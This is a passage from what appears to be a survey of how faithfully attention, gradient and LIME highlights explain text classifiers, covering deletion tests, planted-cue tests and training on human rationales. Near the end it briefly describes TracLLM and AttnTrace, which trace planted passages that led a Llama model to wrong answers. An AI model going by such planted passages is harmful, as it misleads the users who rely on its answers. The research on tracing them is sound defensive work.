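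Even these results don't directly test attention in an ordinary BERT classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras placed an extra attention layer on top of BERT and used the weights from that layer. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues used the weights inside BERT, but they blocked attention between the forbidden words and the other words, so that only the classification token could collect information from both groups. Their result shows that BERT can rely on a word while giving it little attention under these conditions, but not how often an ordinary BERT classifier does so.

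Replacing one set of attention weights is also less conclusive in a Transformer than in the BiLSTMs, where all the information passes through a single weighted average just before the output. In a Transformer, information can bypass the altered weights through residual connections or later layers, so an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the weights were unimportant.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies this problem in models that generate text, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama model with 3.2 billion. The experiments first check that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, and only then test whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention.

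Other work on Transformers uses attention as only one part of the method for producing a rationale. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), concludes that methods combining attention with gradients generally perform better than attention alone. It also reports that attention traced across layers agrees better than raw attention with gradients and with the effects of removing tokens. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) observes that many visualisation tools still present attention patterns as semantic or grammatical relations between words.

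*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that a large language model's attention contains useful information. Its method, AT2, treats the weight from each attention head as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing a source from the model's input. It performs about as well as methods that need far more computation. AT2 is therefore a learned extractor, and its accuracy comes from training on the effects of removal. The training experiments with BERT often use an average over all the heads in the final layer, which involves no such training and weights every head equally.

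## Tests that delete the highlighted words

Deletion tests work with any extractor, so many claims that one extractor is more faithful than another rest on some version of them.

### How much extractors disagree

Extractors often highlight different words. The 17% overlap between gradient times input and attention, against 10% by chance, was typical of the sentiment experiments by Pruthi and colleagues. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text, shared between 11% and 16% of its tokens with each of the other extractors. The closest pair, integrated gradients and a method that builds on it called layer conductance, shared only 49%.

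In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared how extractors rank all the words of a text, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. Excluding attention, the average Kendall's τ between extractors was 0.43 on a BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A τ of 0.11 means that two extractors put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method that passes scores backwards through the network, ranked the words of SST sentences almost identically for the BiLSTM (τ = 0.87) but almost independently for DistilBERT (τ = 0.05). *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found signs that disagreement also grows with model complexity in models trained on tables of data about defendants and borrowers.

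Attention and gradients show low agreement, but on DistilBERT the other extractors also agreed little with each other. Attention rollout's average τ with them was 0.17, slightly higher than their agreement with each other. If agreement measured quality, attention rollout would rank above the others on that model. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading extractors by agreement and use tests designed to diagnose particular faults.

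### Attention, gradients and LIME on ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues scored three extractors by comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). Their classifier runs BERT's output through a BiLSTM with one attention layer, and the attention scores come from that layer. The gradient scores are plain gradients, not multiplied by the embedding. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for the five datasets on which they used BERT.

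| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (full reviews) | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (claims checked against evidence) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
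| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best score in every row on both measures. It has an advantage in this test because it learns its word scores from the classifier's outputs on texts with missing words, which is close to what the test measures. LIME typically needs hundreds of runs of the classifier per text, too many for use in a training loss.

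Gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness on all five datasets in the table, and on the two datasets of very long documents, where DeYoung and colleagues had to replace BERT with older word vectors. The ranking mostly reversed on sufficiency, so a paper that reported only one of the two measures could have recommended either extractor. Attention had the better sufficiency score on four of the five datasets, by 0.009 to 0.015, although neither extractor clearly beat random scores on FEVER and CoS-E. On e-SNLI, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words.

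DeYoung and colleagues did not put select-then-predict models through these tests, because they regarded them as faithful by construction.

### Gradient times input with and without a sign

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested gradient times input but not attention. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the classifier's performance at each step. They then computed the area under the curve of performance against the percentage of words masked. A smaller area is better, because performance falls early if the method has found the important words.

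They combined the products of embedding and gradient into a single score in two ways. Averaging the products gives the same ranking as the dot product, while taking their L2 norm discards their signs. For example, if the products are 0.20 and −0.20, the average is 0 and the L2 norm is 0.28. The table shows how much this choice mattered for BERT.

| Extractor | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
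| Gradient times input, averaged | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient alone, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion (replacing one word at a time) | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The averaged version was no better than random on e-SNLI and tweets, while the length version was the best extractor on both. The length version also beat the averaged one on every dataset for a convolutional network and an LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. Cancellation from layer normalisation would have a similar effect in BERT, but it can't explain the results for the other two networks.

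Occlusion directly measures the effect of replacing one word, without using a gradient, and it did about as badly as the averaged version. The dot product may therefore do badly partly because it estimates the effect of replacing a single word, which is small when several words support the label.

On full-length film reviews, no extractor did meaningfully better than random. LIME had ranked first on ERASER but did not here, even on e-SNLI, which both studies include. The studies differ in their classifiers, in whether they delete or mask words, and in whether they measure probability or performance, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the order.

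### Deletion tests on large language models

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares attention with gradient times input on three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards but far larger than BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues prompted each model to name a label, masked as many words as the human highlight contained, and counted how often the label changed. They also asked each model to list the most important words itself.

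The first attempt failed for a reason unrelated to the extractors. Before any training on e-SNLI, the Mistral model was right 31% of the time on a task with three labels, and masking every input word changed none of its answers. Llama-2 and Llama-3 labelled more than 80% of the pairs as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first). When a model gives almost the same answer to every input, no words are important to that answer, so a flip rate near zero can't show whether the rationale is faithful.

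On FEVER, masking random words changed 12% of Mistral's answers, but masking every word changed less than 2%. Lost information can hardly explain this, so partial masking must have affected the model in some other way.

Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the models on the tasks. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed after this training. The biographies task is to identify a person's medical occupation.

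| Task | Model | Attention | Gradient alone | Gradient times input | Model's own list | Random words | Human highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 16.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 31.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
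| FEVER | Llama-2-7B | 9.0 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 12.4 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| Biographies | Llama-2-7B | 14.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Biographies | Llama-3-8B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

Gradient times input beat attention in eight of the nine rows, but some of the margins were tiny. On FEVER with Mistral, the difference was one text out of 300, and the biographies dataset has only about 100 texts. On e-SNLI with the two Llama models, the lead was large, and attention was only slightly better than random words.

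Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that extractors based on attention or gradients are more faithful than the models' own lists. The best extractor in every row did beat the model's own list, but attention did worse than the list on e-SNLI with Llama-2 and on the biographies with Llama-3. Two of the models' own lists did worse than random words.

In seven of the nine rows, deleting the human highlights changed more labels than deleting the words selected by any extractor. The human and extractor highlights contain the same number of words, so in those rows there was a more effective set than any extractor selected. People had marked their words to justify the correct label, without knowing anything about the model.

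Training also lowered most flip rates on the biographies, where the models already did well. For Mistral, the flip rate for gradient times input fell from 28% to 17%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the trained model had learned to use more clues in each text, so its predictions depended less on the masked ones. The extractor's score may therefore have fallen because the model changed, even if the extractor was as accurate as before.

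### Texts unlike anything in the training data

The 20% rationale reduces the invented film review to four words, "but superb moved deeply". Ordinary reviews don't read like this, so the probability from a classifier trained on them might drop either because evidence is missing or because the text is unusual.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this understates the problem. They agree that the deletion caused the drop in a particular trained classifier, but argue that the size of the drop depends on things unrelated to what the classifier learned, such as the random starting values of its parameters. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred in training, so every word's importance depends on a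 probability that no data shaped. But people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data.

The method of removing words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SNLI and SST texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, lost. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them lowered accuracy the least. Cutting tokens out of the text, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing embeddings with zeros, so even a perfect estimate would describe the classifier's behaviour on especially unnatural inputs.

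The choice between deleting and masking words may matter less for averages over a whole dataset. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports similar sufficiency scores for the two methods across four models, using human highlights, but the scores differed greatly from one model to another. BERT was on average less confident with the highlight alone than with the full text, whereas ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, tended to be more confident.

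### Scores with different limits

Perfect rationales for different models can receive different comprehensiveness scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features, one with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. When every feature is 1, both models output 1 and the weights are the correct importance scores. Removing the features one by one, from most to least important, produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first model's output. The average of these drops, 0.75, is the rationale's comprehensiveness. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Its rationale scores higher because the model relies on fewer features.

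The comprehensiveness score a rationale can reach also depends on how the model combines features. It is lower when either of two words is enough for a prediction, because deleting one has no effect, and higher when the model needs both, because deleting one does as much damage as deleting both.

The differences are large in real classifiers. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and about 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

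normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The possible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for the first of the two adding models and 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. When each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. It takes about a minute for a 100-word text with BERT.

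They applied this to eight extractors, including attention and gradient times input, on twelve classifiers. Normalisation mostly preserved the ranking of extractors within a model, with Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings ranging from 0.81 to 0.99. The ranking of models changed much more, with τ as low as 0.25. Each of the tables above compares extractors on the same model, so this problem should have little effect on their rankings.

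Training can change the limits on a model's scores, which affects claims that a training method makes rationales more faithful. One example is UNIREX, which scored higher than an ordinary classifier. Edin and colleagues suspect that counting the deletions needed to change a decision has the same weakness, since a model that relies on few words changes its decision after fewer deletions. This could explain part of the improvement that Chrysostomou and Aletras found with task scaling.

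### Higher scores from the same highlights

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised deletion scores without changing the rationales. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was a full review, a rationale alone or a review with its rationale removed, which is easy because the three look so different. Their system passes full reviews to the original classifier, so the predictions and highlights for them stay the same. It gives the label a probability of 1 when the input is a rationale alone and 0 when the input is a review without its rationale.

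On the Movies dataset, with the top 10% of words as the rationale, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention, from 0.26 to 0.83 for integrated gradients, and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME, which reversed the order of the three extractors. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above any real extractor's score on the unaltered classifier. Sufficiency improved much less because it was already close to its best value.

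Someone would have to set up such a system deliberately, but a loss that includes comprehensiveness, like the one in UNIREX, could push a classifier towards a milder version of the same behaviour.

Hsia and colleagues also tested the independent evaluator that Jethani and colleagues designed to expose coded selections. They found two simple codes that received optimal scores from it, so a good score doesn't rule out a code.

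### Retraining after each deletion

One way to handle the strange texts that deletion produces is to train a new classifier on them. Hooker and colleagues (2019) did this for images in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which gradient-based extractors did no better than random rankings. However, the test can make a correct rationale look worthless when other words carry the same information. Suppose positive reviews usually contain both "superb" and "moved", and an extractor correctly marks "superb". A classifier retrained on reviews without "superb" can use "moved" instead and do just as well.

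Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this by repeating the extraction. Their method, Recursive ROAR, trains a classifier, scores the words of every text, masks the highest-scoring words (for example, the top 10%), and trains a new classifier on the masked texts. The extractor then uses the new classifier to score the remaining words, and the cycle repeats. In the example, a faithful extractor would mark "moved" in the second round, and performance would fall once both words were masked. An extractor passes if performance falls further than it does when the same number of random words are masked.

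Madsen and colleagues tested four extractors on eight datasets with two types of classifier, RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. They found that an extractor's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, which contradicts earlier, more general conclusions about attention and about gradient methods for images. Under this test, a result for an LSTM on film reviews can't be generalized to RoBERTa or to another dataset.

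Hsia and colleagues point out that retraining produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining. If the original relied on Ellen Marsh's name, a classifier retrained without the name would learn to use sentiment words and give mostly the same answers. Its good performance would obscure how much the original depended on the name. The test also evaluates an extractor over a whole dataset, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a particular highlight is right.

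### Training a classifier to accept missing words

The alternative is to train the classifier on texts with missing words from the start, so that the test can use the same classifier that makes the predictions. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but improved accuracy on shortened texts by as much as 22.9 points.

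The next table shows how this affected four methods on SNLI. Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction when the rest of the text changes. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained on shortened texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained on shortened texts |
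|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.432 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.489 |
| Random search | −0.015 | 0.154 | 0.874 | 0.846 |

On sufficiency, Anchors goes from well ahead of LIME to slightly behind it, and LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06. On the other four datasets in the main comparison, LIME also beats integrated gradients on both measures with either kind of training. Hase and colleagues did not include attention or gradient times input, so the effect on those two is unknown.

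Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. It succeeds because it optimises the score directly, without modelling how the classifier works. Hase and colleagues accept this if the classifier has been trained on shortened texts, and they recommend a more efficient search of the same kind. They are treating the score as the definition of a good rationale. If the score is only indirect evidence of the classifier's reasons, there is less reason to trust a rationale chosen to maximise it.

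*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this idea with the recursive test. It trains one classifier on masked texts, then repeatedly masks the top-scoring words and uses the same classifier to rescore the rest until no words are left. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the masked text is still within the range the classifier learned to handle. An extractor counts as faithful only if masking the words it scores highest lowers performance more than random masking does. The procedure needs no retraining and can run on a single text, which makes it more useful for audits than Recursive ROAR. It doesn't work for an already deployed classifier that was trained without masked texts.

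### Which rankings hold across tests

The most repeatable result is that plain gradients are better than attention at finding words whose removal changes the prediction. This was true on the seven ERASER datasets and in all nine combinations of trained language model and task tested by Fayyaz and colleagues, so it covers quite different models and both deletion and masking. When only the marked words were kept, attention was often slightly better.

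Multiplying the gradient by the embedding has no consistent effect. On the language models, gradient times input was the best extractor for Llama-3 on every task, but for Mistral on e-SNLI it did worse than both attention and the plain gradient. On BERT, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete more words to change decisions when they ranked words by gradient times input than when they ranked them by attention, and the signed version was close to random in tests by Atanasova and colleagues. How a paper reduces each vector to one number can matter more than whether it uses gradients or attention, so a report of results for "gradient times input" is incomplete without that detail.

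LIME's position is less secure than ERASER suggests, since gradients overtook it on BERT when Atanasova and colleagues masked words and measured performance.

Deletion tests do not clearly rank learned extractors as a group relative to other methods. Sufficiency is uninformative for select-then-predict models. UNIREX changes both the classifier and the rationale, so comparing it with gradients on an ordinary classifier mixes the effects of the two changes. L2E leaves the classifier unchanged, which allows a fair comparison, but its results depended heavily on the extractor it copied.

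## Tests with planted cues

Planted-cue tests, unlike deletion tests, score an extractor against a cue that the classifier is known to use. Researchers insert an artificial token into some training texts, let it determine their labels, and confirm that the trained classifier relies on it. They then check whether each extractor ranks the token first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of extraction methods, calls this design important because human highlights alone can't show what a model relies on.

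*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why rationales need to be tested against a known answer. The paper applies four extractors to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction for a short review containing the name "eastwood". The gradient norm gave the name the highest score in the text, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that people's names affected the classifier's predictions couldn't tell from these scores whether they did.

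Another way to get a known answer is to build the network by hand. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) does this with four recurrent networks for simple artificial languages, and all five extractors it tests give wrong highlights. But hand-built networks have little in common with ordinary classifiers, such as one trained on film reviews. Planted cues allow extractors to be tested on ordinary classifiers.

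### Planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: SST2 (review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (full reviews, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding copies of random texts. In each copy, they inserted new tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule, regardless of the original content.

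The researchers tested three rules. Under the single-token rule, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. Under the token-in-context rule, the same two tokens determine the label only if a third token also appears. Under the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appear and the first one gives the label. The last two rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real reviews, such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. For these two rules, the researchers also inserted single cue tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

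Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the cues. Classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing cues. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the labels.

The main measure is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. It uses only the top token for single-token cues and the top two for other cues. Random rankings scored 10% or less on the LSTM.

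### The gradient norm and the dot product

Each cell in the table gives precision on SST2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, in that order. Integrated gradients uses 1,000 steps, with mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Model | Extractor | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 99 / 99 / 99% | 99 / 87 / 99% | 100 / 96 / 100% |
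| BERT | Gradient times input | 29 / 59 / 41% | 58 / 35 / 43% | 31 / 50 / 47% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 71 / 99 / 70% | 58 / 64 / 50% | 71 / 61 / 47% |
| BERT | LIME | 98 / 99 / 100% | 88 / 77 / 59% | 77 / 71 / 78% |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 95 / 100 / 37% | 50 / 50 / 54% | 51 / 52 / 56% |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 100 / 100 / 100% | 76 / 35 / 68% | 92 / 81 / 88% |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 100 / 100 / 100% | 72 / 67 / 95% | 83 / 79 / 95% |
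| LSTM | LIME | 100 / 100 / 100% | 84 / 66 / 85% | 85 / 80 / 66% |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every cue, while gradient times input missed even single-token cues in 41% to 71% of texts. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue and beat the norm in seven of the nine combinations. The norm's precision of about 50% on two-token cues probably means that it usually found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

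The cue's reported average rank suggests how gradient times input went wrong on BERT. On SST2, the single-token cue ranked first in 29% of texts, but its average rank was 17, so its rank in the other 71% must have averaged about 23. That is near the bottom in such short sentences. The figures for the longer texts show the same pattern. A score close to zero would have put the cue in the middle of the ranking, so the cue probably received a large score with the wrong sign. This can happen when slightly lengthening the cue's embedding lowers the class score, even though removing the cue would lower it much more. Ranking by absolute value might have found the cue, but the experiment used only signed scores for gradient times input.

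Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking the norm reduced precision on BERT to between 34% and 46%. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine combinations. Layer normalisation is a likely reason. If it cancels any scaling of the embeddings, the gradients at all points on the path from zero to the text have the same direction, so averaging them leaves the ranking unchanged. Using mask tokens as the baseline raised precision on single-token cues in SST2 from 29% to 71%, while using more steps made little difference.

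Signed gradient times input also did badly on BERT in the deletion tests by Atanasova and colleagues. Deletion tests use unnatural inputs, whereas the classifiers here had seen the planted cues in training, so the two kinds of test are unlikely to share an error. But each result comes from a single training run, and Bastings and colleagues did not test attention.

### Attention on reviews with random labels

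In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention. A model might ignore a planted cue if the original text already predicted the label, so they kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. With two classes, a model that doesn't use the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the original text doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the cue.

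Researchers tested planted cues on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM with one attention layer, much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used, reached more than 97% accuracy. If attention showed which words mattered, nearly all of it should have fallen on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

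In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were irrelevant. When the first half mattered, the relevant articles received 15.9% of the attention on average and the irrelevant ones 5.9%, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points for the relevant articles. One model attended almost exclusively to them, but retrained copies of it did not. When the second half mattered, the relevant articles received 12.0% and the irrelevant ones 12.6%. An auditor could therefore see accurate or misleading highlights depending on the model's random starting values.

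These results fit the earlier experiments in which BiLSTMs passed information to neighbouring words before applying attention. The test shows that attention in such a network is a poor guide to which input words the network relies on, but it doesn't measure attention inside a Transformer.

### Select-then-predict models and images

Zhou and colleagues also tested two select-then-predict models on the beer reviews, one trained by reinforcement learning, as Lei and colleagues had done, and one trained with a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no selection. They set the models to select between 7% and 15% of the words. When all the articles matched the label, both models had near-perfect precision and recall, except that at the lowest selection rate the smooth version tended to pick the first few words of each review, though it still included some articles.

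In the harder version, the models selected almost only articles, but they missed some relevant ones and included irrelevant ones, especially the reinforcement learning model. The rationale was "faithful by construction" because the predictor had received the irrelevant articles, yet these could not have helped it reach its accuracy of more than 97%. A reader would still conclude that they had influenced the label. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the selectors were using a code, the problem that Jethani and colleagues had demonstrated on digits. A code would have helped the selectors little, because the reviews already contained a simple cue that predicted the label almost perfectly.

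This study tested gradient methods only on images. The researchers trained networks to tell similar bird species apart, gave the photographs random labels and altered those in one class, for example by adding a watermark. None of the five extractors, which included plain gradients and LIME, consistently placed nearly all of its scores in the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. The extractors often highlighted the watermark's location when the watermark was present, but not when the network had relied on its absence. Word highlights have the same limitation because they can't mark an absent word.

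### From planted tokens to ordinary evidence

A planted token is about the easiest evidence for an extractor to find. It appears nowhere in the original data, always determines the label and competes with no other evidence. An extractor that misses it on a given type of model can hardly be trusted to find a reviewer's name that shifts the prediction slightly. Finding the token is much weaker evidence that an extractor is reliable, because precision on single-token cues was a poor guide even to precision on two-token cues. On IMDB with the LSTM, the precision of gradient times input fell from 100% to 35% when the cue needed a second token.

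The gradient norm also has an advantage in these tests that it would lose on ordinary reviews. When a single cue determines the prediction, the token the output is most sensitive to is likely to be that cue. In a mixed review, it could equally be a word that counts against the prediction, because the norm has no sign.

Making the rest of the text informative again removes the single correct answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate what Shapley values would require if a perfectly accurate model could also learn from the original input:

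cue's share of the total importance ≥ 1.5 − r

At r = 0.5 the share must be 100%, but at r = 0.8 any share of at least 70% is acceptable. A highly realistic test could therefore detect only large errors.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier planted cues as extreme cases and use actors' names instead. They linked one name to positive film reviews and another to negative ones, in about 0.3% of nearly 25,000 training texts. Although the cue was rare, GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one.

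The researchers then found the few attention heads that carried most of the effect and built an extractor from them:

score of token i = sum over selected heads of (attention weight of i × label evidence at i)

The label evidence is how much the head's transformed vector from that position favours one label over the other. This extractor and LIME both separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did. The extractor also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores than LIME did, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. With the selected heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is independent evidence that these heads carried the cue. The comparison is still biased towards the new extractor, because the researchers designed it after studying the same type of cue. They warn that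 it could mark a final full stop if the model had gathered information from the whole sentence at that position.

### Larger language models

GPT-2 is small, and tests on larger models don't repeat the full comparison between attention, the gradient norm and gradient times input. The closest is the verb test by Arras and colleagues, which covers the two gradient methods, although its known answer comes from grammar and not from a planted cue. The norm had a large lead on BERT and on the small version of GPT-2, where it put the subject among the top two tokens in 59% of cases, against 26% for gradient times input. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the order reversed, with 28% for the norm and 37% for gradient times input, while random scores reached 24%. The results were almost the same at three billion parameters. The advice to prefer the norm on BERT therefore doesn't carry over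 to Llama, where neither method did well.

Plain gradients also did badly in *TracLLM* (2025), which tests whether extractors can find planted passages that led an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to a wrong answer. Their precision was between 5% and 33%, compared with 78% to 98% for the best method. Removing one passage at a time reached only 17% to 34%. This is probably the saturation problem across whole passages, since each text contained several planted passages and one was often enough to cause the wrong answer.

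Attention does better on this task if the extractor processes the weights first. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages only the highest attention weights within each passage and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages. On one question-answering dataset its precision was 95%, compared with 80% for the method in *TracLLM*. The paper reports that averaging over all the tokens works less well, because few tokens in an influential passage receive high weights and because attention is divided when several passages are each sufficient. Finding a passage is also easier than finding a word, because attention on a neighbouring word still identifies the right passage.

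## Accuracy when classifiers are trained to match human rationales

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez described explanation regularisation, which trains a classifier to match human rationales, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Liu and Avci applied it to text classification in 2019. According to Joshi and colleagues, both papers used squared error to compare machine and human rationales, and relied on general rules about which features should matter instead of highlighting each training example. Later researchers have tried other extractors, losses and sources of highlights, with very mixed results, probably in part because the rationale loss acts on different parts of the classifier depending on the extractor.

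### Which parameters each loss can change

Training adjusts a parameter only if a small change in it would change the loss. The task loss depends on the whole classifier, but the rationale loss depends only on the parts that help produce the rationale.

With gradient times input, a token's score already contains a derivative, and training has to differentiate that score again with respect to each parameter. Take a network that reads a single token with a one-number embedding x and has one parameter in each of two layers, w and v:

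f = v × (w × x)²

The derivative of f with respect to x is 2vw²x, so the gradient-times-input score is s = 2vw²x². With x = 2, w = 0.5 and v = 0.3, the score is 0.6. If people did not highlight this token, training should lower the score, and it needs two more derivatives to do so:

ds/dv = 2w²x² = 2

ds/dw = 4vwx² = 2.4

Neither is zero, so the rationale loss changes both layers. In a Transformer, it reaches nearly every parameter from the embeddings to the classification head. One exception is the constant that the head adds to a class score, because that constant has no effect on the gradient. Training takes more time and memory than usual because the software has to keep the first backward pass and differentiate through it.

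Final-layer attention weights depend on that layer's queries and keys, which depend on the vectors from the layers below. A loss on these attention weights can therefore change the query and key parameters and the layers below. It can't directly change the final layer's value parameters, its feed-forward network or the classification head, because none of these affects the attention weights. The task loss still trains those parts, and they may adapt to the new attention weights.

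If the loss uses an average over heads, it also doesn't determine which heads should change. An average weight of 0.5 on "superb" could mean that all 12 heads give it 0.5, or that six give it 1 and six give it 0. The two cases can affect the prediction very differently because each head has its own value vectors.

As with UNIREX, a loss that compares a learned extractor's scores with human highlights affects the classifier only through a shared encoder, unless the researchers add a faithfulness loss. The table shows what the comparison with human highlights can change when there is no faithfulness loss.

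| Part of the classifier | Gradient times input | Final-layer attention | Learned extractor, shared encoder | Learned extractor, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and lower layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final layer's queries and keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final layer's values and feed-forward network | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Classification head | Yes | No | No | No |

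### The set-up of ER-TEST

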